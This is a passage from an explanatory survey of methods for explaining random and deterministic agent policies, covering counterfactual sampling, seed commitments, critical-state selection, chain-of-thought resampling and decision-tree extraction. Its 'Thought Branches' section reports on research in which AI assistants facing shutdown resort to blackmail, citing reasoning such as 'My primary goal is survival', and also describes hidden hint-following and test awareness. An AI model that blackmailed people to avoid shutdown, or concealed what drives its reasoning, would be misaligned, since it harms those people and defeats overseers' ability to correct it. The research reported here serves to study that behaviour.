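| Single number | 0.9 | above 0.73, so long | above 0.88, so long |

Both robots have the same action probabilities at both levels of risk, but one would have switched and the other would not. This difference depends on the noise values as well as the sampler, because other values would have given other answers.

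If nobody logged the noise, the best available answer is a probability. Of the 27 days in 100 when the robot takes the long route at the higher risk, it would still take it at the lower risk on about 12, so under both samplers the chance that it would have switched is 56%. Other samplers with the same action probabilities can give different figures. If the program mixed the sensor readings into its seed, a different risk could produce an unrelated random number, and the chance would be 88%. If a contrived sampler assigned the long route to numbers below 0.27 at the higher risk and above 0.88 at the lower risk, the robot would certainly have switched. With only the action probabilities, we can say that the chance of switching is between 56% and 100%.

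Oberst and Sontag narrow the range with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $i$ happened, and a change in circumstances turns each probability $p_j$ into $p'_j$. A different outcome $j$ could have happened instead only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

The result changes only if the alternative's probability rose relative to that of the action drawn. Lowering the slip risk from 10% to 5% multiplies the short route's probability by 1.2 and the long route's by 0.44, so Tuesday's trip could have changed, but on Monday the robot would still have taken the short route. The sampler with the unrelated random number breaks this rule, since it would have sent the robot the long way on 12% of such Mondays for no reason connected with the risk.

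Comparing one number with a cut-off satisfies the rule when there are two actions, but not always when there are more. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one happens. A different action would have made the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the sampler lists the outcomes in numerical order, the counterfactual outcome is the third, although its probability fell while the second one's stayed the same. If it lists the fourth before the third, the counterfactual outcome is the fourth. No experiment can show which order is correct, because both produce the same probabilities before and after the change.

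The Gumbel-max sampler always satisfies the stability rule, but the rule is an assumption. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) treats Gumbel-max as one of a large family of functions that all reproduce the same probabilities. It trains a function from this family for a specific purpose, such as estimating a treatment's effect with as little variance as possible. It also proves that with three or more outcomes, Gumbel-max sometimes changes the result more often than the probabilities require, and that no single function avoids this for every pair of distributions.

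Low variance is a good criterion for estimating an average effect, but not for explaining what the courier robot did on Tuesday. The robot's designers wrote a particular sampler, and a faithful counterfactual has to come from that sampler. The robot's own draws are a favourable case because an engineer can read the code instead of choosing an assumption, and can log the noise instead of guessing it.

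### Luck in the world

Nobody can log the random noise that determines whether the courier slips on the floor. Suppose it takes the short route and slips, and we ask whether it would still have slipped if the risk had been 5%. Under the stability rule, the probability is one half. If changing the risk meant drawing new, independent noise, the probability would be 5%. No record of the trip can show which answer is right, so any explanation that uses such a counterfactual should state the assumption behind it.

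Oberst and Sontag faced this problem in a medical setting, where the randomness is in how patients respond. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a good treatment policy. They then trained a new policy on these records, with glucose levels and diabetes status hidden. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimate of its average result was also too optimistic, because it used the same flawed model of the patients.

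It had the advantage of giving a separate prediction for each patient. In about 10% of cases, the model implied that a patient who had died would probably have lived under the new policy, a claim a doctor can check against the patient's notes. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the same model to explain a disappointing outcome. They look for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the real one in at most $k$ places. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it compares repeating the original action with using up one of the remaining changes, and it takes its transition probabilities from the noise that fits what really happened. Let $h(s,r,c)$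 be the best expected reward over the last $r$ steps from state $s$ with $c$ changes left, let $a_r$ be the action really taken at that point, and let $P_r$ be the adjusted probabilities. Then

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{R(s,a_r) + \sum_{s'} P_r(s' \mid s,a_r)\, h(s',r-1,c),\ \ \max_{a \neq a_r}\Big(R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_r(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big)\Big\}$$

They applied it to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, treating the topic of each weekly session as the action. With up to three changes of topic, most patients' expected outcomes would have improved only modestly, though 20% of patients would have improved by more than 3%. For one patient the improvement was 9.5%. The main suggestion was to replace some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, starting when the patient's depression began to worsen. A clinical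 psychologist found this sensible. They acknowledge that the usefulness of such explanations depends crucially on the chosen causal model, and they didn't test the explanations on therapists. The explanations also don't show why the therapist chose those topics, only what other choices might have achieved.

The choice of model can also affect which agents are blamed when several act together. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) starts from the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The paper models each agent's action as a fixed function of the agent's information and some noise, then changes one or more actions and keeps the noise the same. Only actions can be causes in this framework. If the courier's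 parcel arrives late, the choice of the long route may be a cause, but the 0.9 is part of the fixed background.

Their main concern is that common definitions of a cause overlook how agents respond to each other. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee. An assassin who poisons the coffee only if the antidote is already there then adds the poison, and the victim survives. An influential definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival because the victim would have died from the poison without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote.

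Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed a definition that accounts for each agent's policy and tested it on Goofspiel, a card game. Judged by their definition, the influential definition misjudged at least two actions in most 12-action games, and the plain but-for test misjudged at least three. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting this was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. These figures also assume a Gumbel-max model.

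### Keeping the noise in a language model

Language models also generate text by random draws. If a user edits a prompt and runs the model again, both the prompt and the random numbers change, so the user can't tell which one changed the answer. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) samples with the Gumbel-max method and reuses the random numbers from the original answer. A user can then change a character's name in a story and see how that particular story would have continued. The paper also uses the method to look for social bias by changing attributes such as a fictional person's sex.

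Suppose a model chooses between "short" and "long" by adding logged noise to each word's score and picking the higher total. The scores are 1 and 0 and the noise is 0.2 and 1.5, so it picks "long". If an edit to the prompt raises the score for "short" to 1.1, the totals are 1.3 and 1.5, and the model still picks "long". If the edit raises that score to 1.4, the model picks "short". The two texts then differ, and the same noise is combined with different probabilities for later words, so a small edit can still lead to a very different ending. The result also depends on the sampler, as it does for the courier, and a company that samples another way would need to reuse its own sampler's noise.

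### Proving that the draw was fair

A log helps only if people can trust it. Suppose the courier's operator wants a certain customer's parcel to go the long way. The operator could try seeds until one sends it that way, which would take fewer than four attempts on average, and then log that seed. A replay would match the log in every detail, even though the operator had chosen the outcome.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses how an organisation can prove that it followed its stated procedure, including any random choices. One of its examples is the lottery for some US immigrant visas. The State Department had to cancel the results in 2011 because a programming error caused most of the winners to come from the first two days of applications.

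Before the day's trips, the operator can publish a cryptographic commitment to the seed, a kind of digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the seed but exposes any later change to it. The operator could still try out seeds before committing, so the final seed should also depend on a public number that nobody controls and that becomes known only after the commitment, such as a lottery result or a dice roll in front of witnesses. Anyone who later learns the committed seed can combine it with the public number and check every draw.

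The operator should keep the seed secret until the trips are over, because a thief who knew the seed and the policy could work out each day's route in advance. If the operator never wants to reveal the seed, a zero-knowledge proof can help. This is a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation followed the agreed rules without disclosing its private inputs.

Such a proof could convince the customer that nobody singled out the parcel for the long route and that the robot applied a 27% chance. It would not show that 27% was the right chance, because an operator who set the temperature far too high could pass the same check.

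## What can many runs show that a single run cannot?

A log can be used to prove that one draw was fair, but most people who judge an agent have no log and see it act only a few times. A visitor who watches the courier robot on five dry days has a 79% chance ($1 - 0.73^5$) of seeing it take the long route at least once, and might then suspect a problem with the short route. In the other 21% of cases, the visitor sees only short trips and might conclude that the robot always takes the short route.

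Estimates of how often a policy takes the short route improve slowly with more trips. If $p$ is the true probability of the short route, the share of short trips among $n$ independent trips has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the courier, that is about 0.10 after 20 trips and 0.04 after 100, and it takes nearly 2,000 trips to reach 0.01. Comparing two robots is even harder. A robot with a temperature of 1 takes the short route 73% of the time, and one with a temperature of 0.5 takes it 88% of the time. After 20 trips by each, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.12, which is almost as large as the true difference of 0.15.

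*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested three language models on explaining an agent's wrong actions, with 20 cases for each model. The models justified the wrong action in 80–95% of cases. A result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with true rates from about 58% to 92%, and 19 out of 20 with rates from 76% to 99%. The rates are clearly high, but ranking the models would take at least 100 cases each. All the cases also came from one eight-day period, and the logs don't show how they were selected. Larger samples chosen in the same way would have the same bias.

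Someone who can read the outputs of the courier's network doesn't need to count trips, because 0.73 is one of those outputs. Counting is still useful for questions about long series of choices. For example, an agent that takes its usual action 99% of the time will take a different one at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. Model checking can sometimes calculate such probabilities exactly, but otherwise someone has to estimate them by running the agent many times.

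### Choosing which states to look at

Watching whole runs is slow, so some methods pick out a few states by how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call this execution certainty. They divide the entropy of the agent's actions by the largest value it could have with $N$ actions:

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\ln \hat\pi(a \mid s)$$

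Here $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agent took action $a$. A score of 0 means the agent always took the same action, and 1 means it took all actions equally often. Calculated from its true probabilities, the courier's score is 0.84 on dry days and 0.28 on icy ones. The method then produces short video clips of the most and least certain states.

Action counts have the same sampling problem, because an agent that has visited a state only once scores 0 there, as if it were certain. After two dry-day trips, there is still a 61% chance that the courier took the same route both times and scores 0. Sequeira and Gervasio also include visits from training, to capture situations that were hard to learn. With those visits included, a courier that split 50 exploratory trips evenly between the routes and then took the short route 50 times would score 0.81, although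 it no longer chooses at random.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for states where it matters a great deal which action the agent takes. One of their definitions counts a state as critical if the policy's entropy is below a threshold. The other uses action values, and requires the best action to beat the average of all $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions by more than a threshold $t$:

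$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

For the courier, the left-hand side is 0.5 on dry days and 1.5 on icy ones, so a threshold of 1 makes only icy days critical.

The entropy definition works best for agents trained with an entropy bonus. Such an agent acts randomly where doing so loses little reward, so an even spread over actions suggests that the choice hardly matters. Without the bonus, training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical. Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can sometimes collect the bonus without varying its behaviour. For example, if a car caps steering commands at some limit, a policy can spread its commands widely beyond that limit while the car always turns by the same amount.

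The value-based definition can also be misleading, because a single terrible action raises the score. If the courier could also drive down a staircase, with a value of −100, the dry-day score would rise from 0.5 to about 36. Acting at random would then be disastrous, but the choice between the two routes would matter no more than before.

Huang and colleagues tested the value-based method on two driving policies, one trained less than the other. The better policy crashed once every 700 time steps on average, and the other once every 640. If crashes are independent, an observer would need to watch each policy for about 670,000 steps before the expected difference in crashes reached twice its standard error. Huang and colleagues showed people ten critical states from each policy. After seeing these, people chose to take control from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better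 one. People who had watched a one-minute run or seen randomly chosen states showed no such difference. A few well-chosen states can therefore be more informative than ordinary driving, at least when the policies fail in recognisable situations.

### What an even spread means

Sequeira and Gervasio interpret an even spread as a sign that the agent is unsure what to do and may need help or more training, while Huang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the choice hardly matters. Either interpretation can be right. A courier that splits its choices evenly may be barely trained, but it may also have two equally good routes, a very high temperature, or no way to tell two rooms apart. More training would help only if the courier is barely trained. The entropy is the same in every case, so an explainer also needs the action values, some measure of knowledge uncertainty, and the designers'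 reason for using a random policy.

A low spread does not prove competence either. One of Sequeira and Gervasio's agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. They gave it a penalty of 10,000 for drowning, twice the reward for getting across. In 2,000 test games it never drowned and never got past the first level. A clip of this agent reliably staying out of the water might look like a skill it had learned well.

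### Language models as random policies

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a stochastic policy over text. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The network gives the probability of the next token directly, but the probability of a final answer is a sum over every text that could lead to that answer, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

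Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at every token of a model's answer. At position $t$, they took each likely token $w$ in turn, sampled many continuations and recorded the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$, the distribution at that position is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. They found "forking tokens", where the distribution changes abruptly. In one example, the correct answer was Robin Tunney, and it remained the most likely answer until the 34th token. After that token, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. Someone who read only the finished text would see a confident error, with no sign that the model had been likely to answer correctly a few words earlier.

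### Does a stated reason make a difference?

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single chain of thought is "fundamentally inadequate" evidence that the reasons it gives caused the model's decision. The chain is one sample from many the model could have written. A sentence in it may look decisive even though the model would usually have made the same decision without it.

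Their main example is a test scenario in which an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." The researchers collected 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For every sentence in a chain, they kept the text before it and sampled 100 new continuations. Another language model sorted the results into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

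Regenerating a sentence once isn't enough to remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore measured each sentence's resilience:

1. Regenerate the text from the sentence's position onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them.
3. If the two are similar enough, move to the new sentence and regenerate from there. Otherwise, stop.

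The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. To measure an idea's effect, they used only continuations in which it never came back, and compared the outcomes with those when the original sentence was present:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big(p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ never returns})\ \big\|\ p(\text{outcome} \mid S \text{ present})\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

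Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, surviving about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, raising the courier's probability of taking the short route from 73% to 75% gives a divergence of 0.001, and raising it to 76.5% gives 0.003. Sampling error alone gives a larger divergence, about 0.01 on average, between two batches of 100 runs from the same distribution when there are two outcomes and neither is rare. A score this low for a single sentence is therefore no evidence of an effect, and Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding.

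Sentences that formed a plan had more effect, but some of that may come from the method. It keeps only continuations that never mention the plan again, and when the plan is to blackmail, the model has probably already turned to something else in those continuations. The method therefore selects partly on the outcome. This makes the importance of plans harder to interpret, but it is less likely to explain the low scores for self-preservation.

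The researchers also compared resampling with inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or other chains mostly had little effect on the outcome. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit what it was writing, so an insertion that changes nothing is weak evidence that the idea has no influence.

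Many runs can also show how common a line of reasoning is. *Global CoT analysis* groups similar steps from up to 1,000 chains of thought for one prompt into a graph. In about half of 150 chains for one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be in a test. Someone who read only one of those chains could easily have concluded that the model always reasons this way, or never does.

### Replications and objections

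*Thought Branches* also studied reasoning that leaves out a real influence. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, along with the opening of one of these chains. The longer the opening, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They concluded that the hint had influenced the reasoning slightly at many points.

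*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* repeated this experiment with two smaller models. With the full chain, the share of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in one model and from 31% to 77% in the other. But the smaller models also tended to follow chains that led to the correct answer, so they may go along with most reasoning they are given. The replication also found that the 47 problems in the original data contained only 38 different questions. It did not retest the self-preservation result.

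*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) provides some indirect support for that result. The study sampled eight chains for each prompt, cut them off at five points and drew eight answers from each. It concluded that written reasoning is largely a rationalisation after the fact in current models' decisions about safety.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026) object that resampling explains a distribution of possible steps, while a user may want to understand the particular chain on the screen. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one step at a time and measures how much less likely the rest of the same text becomes. It needs about one pass through the model per step and generates no new text. On a set of maths problems, its scores matched the model's behaviour up to 15–30% better than those of an earlier method that masks sentences.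 The earlier method may be a weak baseline, since *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found it no better at identifying which steps depend on each other than choosing the most recent steps.

The objection is fair, but AttriCoT has the same weakness that Macar and colleagues found in handwritten edits. A chain with a missing step may be one the model would never write. Neither AttriCoT nor resampling can explain why the model sampled this chain rather than another, because neither method keeps the random numbers fixed.

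### How many samples are enough?

At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations, and 20 such chains need 100,000. Macar and colleagues consider the computation required to be their method's main limitation, and think the method is better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy improves with more sampled continuations, using 100 multiple-choice questions, two fairly small models and 1.77 billion generated tokens. The error shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of continuations, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations. The estimated answers jumped around from one token to the next when there were few continuations, but with hundreds the curves became smooth except at a few real forks.

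This pattern made it possible to save samples by pooling results from neighbouring positions between forks. In one setting, 5 continuations with pooling were as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 were as accurate as about 100, but pooling gave no benefit at 100. It was slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest forks, which matter most for explaining why the model reached its answer.

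Reproducing the model's earlier state is another source of error. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) estimated whether individual tokens had helped or hurt a model on maths problems, using 1 to 16 continuations per option. Two identical batches of requests with the same random seeds disagreed on 9–23% of the estimates, because tiny rounding differences arise from how the software groups its calculations. Sending the earlier text back as a new prompt, which is the usual method, added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Software designed to avoid these rounding differences eliminated the disagreement.

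Most of the changes were from some effect to none or the reverse, and they seemed to cancel out on average. Results averaged over many sentences, like those for self-preservation, should therefore be fairly reliable. A list of the most important tokens in one chain is much less reliable, because small errors affect which tokens are on it.

### What resampling leaves hidden

Unlimited samples would show exactly how a sentence changes the distribution of outcomes, but not how the network computes those outcomes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes researchers deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12. So the answer didn't depend on that written step, but the network may have done the same calculation internally, remembered the answer or used some other method.

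The same applies to blackmail. Removing "My primary goal is survival" from the chain leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, and they may still influence the model even if no sentence in the chain mentions survival. The experiment with hints shows that such unwritten influences exist. Researchers could test for this one by removing the planned shutdown from the emails and comparing how often the model blackmails. This would identify a cause in the prompt but wouldn't show how the network uses it. To learn that, they would have to examine and change the network's internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans.

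## How do explanations of deterministic controllers differ?

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so one query to its network is enough to learn that action, without repeated sampling. The greedy courier takes the short route on a dry day and will do so on every later day with identical sensor readings. An engineer can then change a reading, query the network again, and find exactly where the action changes.

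### Where the action changes

Suppose the greedy courier reads the slip risk as a whole-number percentage from 0 to 40, and also the parcel's colour (red, blue or green), which doesn't affect its choice. It takes the short route when the risk is 15% or less, assuming it breaks ties in favour of that route. On a day with a 10% risk, the smallest change that would alter its action is a rise of six points, to 16%. It also has a definite reason for not taking the long route that day, because the long route is worth 5 and the short one is worth 6.

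Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, automate this kind of analysis for any deterministic policy that they can query, without looking inside it. They describe a state as a list of features, some numerical ($N$) and some categorical ($C$), and define the distance between two states as

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbf{1}(x_j \neq x'_j)$$

One point of slip risk and one change of colour both count as 1, and two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The robustness region contains every state that a chain of neighbours connects to the starting state without the action ever changing. A minimal counterfactual is a nearest state in which the policy takes a different action. The search works outwards from the starting state:

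1. Take the next state from a queue, which at first holds only the starting state, and ask the policy for its action.
2. If the action is the original one, add the state to the region and put its unseen neighbours at the back of the queue.
3. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and don't search beyond it.
4. When the queue is empty, keep the recorded states that are nearest to the start.

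This search can't miss a closer counterfactual. Every state nearer than the nearest counterfactual has the original action by definition, so a shortest path to that counterfactual runs through the region. For the courier with a red parcel, the region has 48 states (16 risk levels for each of three colours), and the only minimal counterfactual is a 16% risk with the same parcel. The search is slow when the region is large, so a shorter version stops once it has found every counterfactual at the smallest distance.

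Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on the Taxi game, at three stages of an agent's training. In one state, the taxi stood beside its passenger. The untrained agent tried to drive into a wall, and its region had 9 states. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked the passenger up, with a region of 3 states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step made both agents drive instead. In another state, the taxi had to drive to the passenger. The half-trained agent went the wrong way and had a region of 1 state, while the fully trained agent went the right way and had a region of 125 states.

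A large region is not in itself a sign of a good decision. Picking up a passenger is correct in very few situations, so its region should be small. In MiniGrid, a simple maze game, Elashkin and Grumberg found a region of 16 states for one forward move and only 2 for another, and they interpreted the second as a lack of confidence. The size alone doesn't support that interpretation, because the different actions in neighboring states might be correct. Their general claim, that training shrinks the regions of precise actions and enlarges those of navigation actions, is based on very few starting states.

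The answers also depend on how the user describes the state. If the courier's sensor reported tenths of a percent, the same boundary would be 51 steps away instead of 6, and a change of colour would look much smaller by comparison. Some states in a region may never occur, the same problem that marginal hiding had with road signs that don't exist. The nearest different action may also not be the one the user has in mind. A passenger who asks why the taxi didn't drop someone off needs the nearest state in which it would, and that state may lie beyond the boundary where the search stopped.

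For a stochastic policy, we need another criterion in place of "the same action". The Boltzmann courier at temperature 1 takes the short route 77% of the time at a 9% risk, 73% at 10% and 69% at 11%, so a region with exactly the same probability would contain only the three parcel colours. We could instead use the region where the short route remains the more likely choice. This is almost the same region as before, but the robot takes the long route on up to half the days inside it. If we allow the probability to change by up to five percentage points, the region shrinks to risks of 9%, 10% and 11%. A user could also ask what would make the short route 90% likely, which would require the risk to fall to 4%. These are all sensible questions, but somebody has to choose a threshold for each.

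Running the search unchanged on sampled actions would be a mistake. The starting state has four neighbours, and there is a 72% chance that the robot samples the long route in at least one of them. If it does, the search would return a counterfactual one step away, perhaps a change of colour, purely because of random sampling.

### Causes in a fixed policy

STACHE finds the changes that alter an action, but a user may also want to know how responsible each feature was for the action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) treats "the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$" as a statement that is either true or false, and applies a standard definition of a cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a feature's value is a cause if changing it makes the statement false, possibly after other features are set to values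 that would not change the action by themselves.

The last clause matters when features overlap, as the courier's floor sensor and warning light do. Suppose the greedy courier takes the long route if either one signals ice, and today both do. Changing only one of them leaves the robot on the long route, but with the light off, the sensor decides. The method's responsibility score takes this into account:

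$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{t\,(1+\beta)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the smallest number of other features that must be set first, $t$ is the number of ways to set them, and $\sigma$ adds up, over those ways, the share of the feature's possible values that change the action. For the sensor, $\beta$ is 1 and $t$ is 2, because the light has two settings. One of the sensor's two values changes the action when the light is off, and neither does when the light is on, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. The sensor's score is 0.5/(2 × 2) = 0.125, and the light's is the same. The pair scores 0.25, because one of its four combinations changes the action with nothing else set first.

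These scores depend on the range of values the designer allows. If the courier's risk reading can range from 0% to 40%, 25 of the 41 readings would switch the robot from the short route to the long one, so the risk scores 0.61. If the scale ran to 100%, the score would be 0.84, even though the robot would behave the same way.

For questions about rewards, Nashed and colleagues use a different causal model that includes the calculation of the policy. In one scenario, a robot turned left on a grid with four goals, and the rewards at two of them were causes of the turn. When the researchers raised the reward for a repair from −1 to +2, only one of those goals remained a cause, because the robot now did best by repairing itself repeatedly and would never visit the other. This helps reveal badly designed rewards. But changing a reward in this model recalculates the policy. If the penalty for slipping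 doubled, the recalculated policy would take the long route, while a courier whose network has finished training would behave as before. The explanation therefore fits a program that recalculates its policy better than one that has stopped learning.

They also showed 189 people clips of simulated driving and asked them to rank seven explanations of each manoeuvre. People preferred the causal explanations to those from older methods that used the same type of information. But in the paper's example, the causal explanation of a lane change mentions the lane, the time to a collision and the empty lane alongside, while the explanation it is compared with mentions only the lane. Participants may just have preferred more information, as people did in the survey by van der Waa and colleagues.

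If the policy is stochastic, "the robot takes the long route in this state" is neither true nor false. An explainer can replace it with a statement about probability, such as "the long route has a chance above 25%", but this again needs a threshold. Or the explainer can hold the random number fixed, so that the true-or-false method works again, but only for that draw. On Tuesday the courier drew 0.9, and with that number it would have taken the short route only if the risk had fallen to 4%. If it had drawn 0.8, a fall to 8% would have been enough. In *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead sample many alternative worlds from a probabilistic model and rank the causes of a decision by what happens in them.

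### Trees in place of networks

A region explains one decision at a time. To explain the whole policy, one can try to replace the network with a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state to reach an action. The greedy courier needs only one test, whether the slip risk is above 15%.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method for extracting such trees. A trained network first plays the game, and VIPER fits a tree to its recorded actions. The tree plays next, because its mistakes lead to states that the network would rarely visit. The network labels those states with the actions it would have taken, and VIPER fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

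Copying every action equally well would waste effort on choices that hardly matter. VIPER therefore samples each state for training in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the value of the network's own action minus that of the worst one. For the courier this is 1 on dry days and 3 on icy days, so icy days count three times as much. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly on Pong (with the positions of the ball and paddle as input), on a toy version of Pong, and on Cartpole.

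A tree's simple structure also makes it possible to prove things about it. For toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues expressed "the ball never gets past the paddle" as a logical formula and gave it to a solver, which found a starting position from which the tree would lose. Making the paddle slightly longer removed the problem. The proof doesn't guarantee anything about the network that the tree imitates.

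It is less clear whether people can understand these trees. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program can always trace the rules that led to an action, but no person can work through a very deep tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that smaller trees can sometimes perform as well as VIPER's. Some policies don't suit trees at all, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that trees extracted from them perform poorly.

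Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compared trees with two kinds of regression as replacements for networks that play two Atari games and Lunar Lander. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each network's play, computed Shapley values to describe which features it relied on, and fitted the replacements to its actions. For two of the three training methods, the trees earned nearly the same return as the networks in the Atari games. (The third had produced networks that always took the same action.)

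Linear regression did worst because it treats the action's number as a quantity and rounds the result. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right one, so a prediction halfway between left and right becomes "main engine". *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025), which ReShap builds on, also treats actions as quantities, averaging their numbers in its Shapley formula for deterministic policies. Averaging makes sense for a speed, or for two opposite actions coded as −1 and 1, but not for a list of unrelated actions.

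A high return doesn't make a replacement a good explanation of the original network. For one of the Lunar Lander agents, logistic regression took the same action as the network in 73% of states and earned almost twice the network's return. A tree agreed with the network in 78% of states but earned less than half its return. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure, which is right for someone who wants a better controller. But a replacement that lands much better than the original describes a different policy.

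They also asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four states, and recorded their answers, response times and trust in the tree. The paper presents the results only as charts. It is also unclear which tree the participants saw, because the four questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the paper's worked path through that tree uses features 13, 7 and 11. The features are unnamed numbers from inside the network, so a correct answer shows only that someone can compare a number with a threshold. The paper cuts the printed trees to three levels for readability but reports returns for the full trees, so the tree a reader sees is not the one that earned those returns.

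### What a tree loses when the policy is random

VIPER can also imitate a stochastic network. If the network has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This is reasonable for a Boltzmann policy, because the differences between its log-probabilities are the differences in Q-value divided by the temperature. But the decision tree VIPER produces still gives only one action per state.

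Replacing the Boltzmann courier's policy with a tree that always takes the short route on dry days slightly increases earnings per trip. But a customer who relied on the tree to explain the original policy would predict the wrong route on the 27% of dry days when the courier doesn't take the short one.

In the look-alike rooms, a tree without memory that always goes right never delivers from one of the rooms. In matching pennies, a tree that always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who notices. Likewise, if a tree always sent the courier the short way, the thief would wait there every day, and the courier's average return would be −4.

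VIPER's weights would not reveal this. When two actions each have a probability of 50%, the difference between their log probabilities is zero. The method then treats the state as one where the choice doesn't matter, even though always taking the same action there ruins the policy.

A tree could avoid the problem by storing probabilities at its ends, but the percentages usually displayed there measure how well the tree's questions separate the recorded states. In ReShap's example, one end covers 76,141 recorded states, and the network took action 7 in 99.7% of them. An end marked "73% short" could describe the Boltzmann courier on dry days, or a greedy courier on a mixture of days that the tree does not separate.

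Some controllers allow several actions in a state without giving any of them a probability. *dtControl* (2020) is a tool that turns formally verified controllers of this kind into decision trees that keep their guarantees. Picking one of the allowed actions in each state makes the trees much smaller. In 5 of the 8 cases where this was possible, the tree needed fewer than ten questions. But *dtControl 2.0* (2021) notes that picking one action can break a guarantee of eventually reaching a goal. For example, if a controller lets the courier either wait or set off, since it can still deliver after waiting, a tree that always picks "wait" never delivers.

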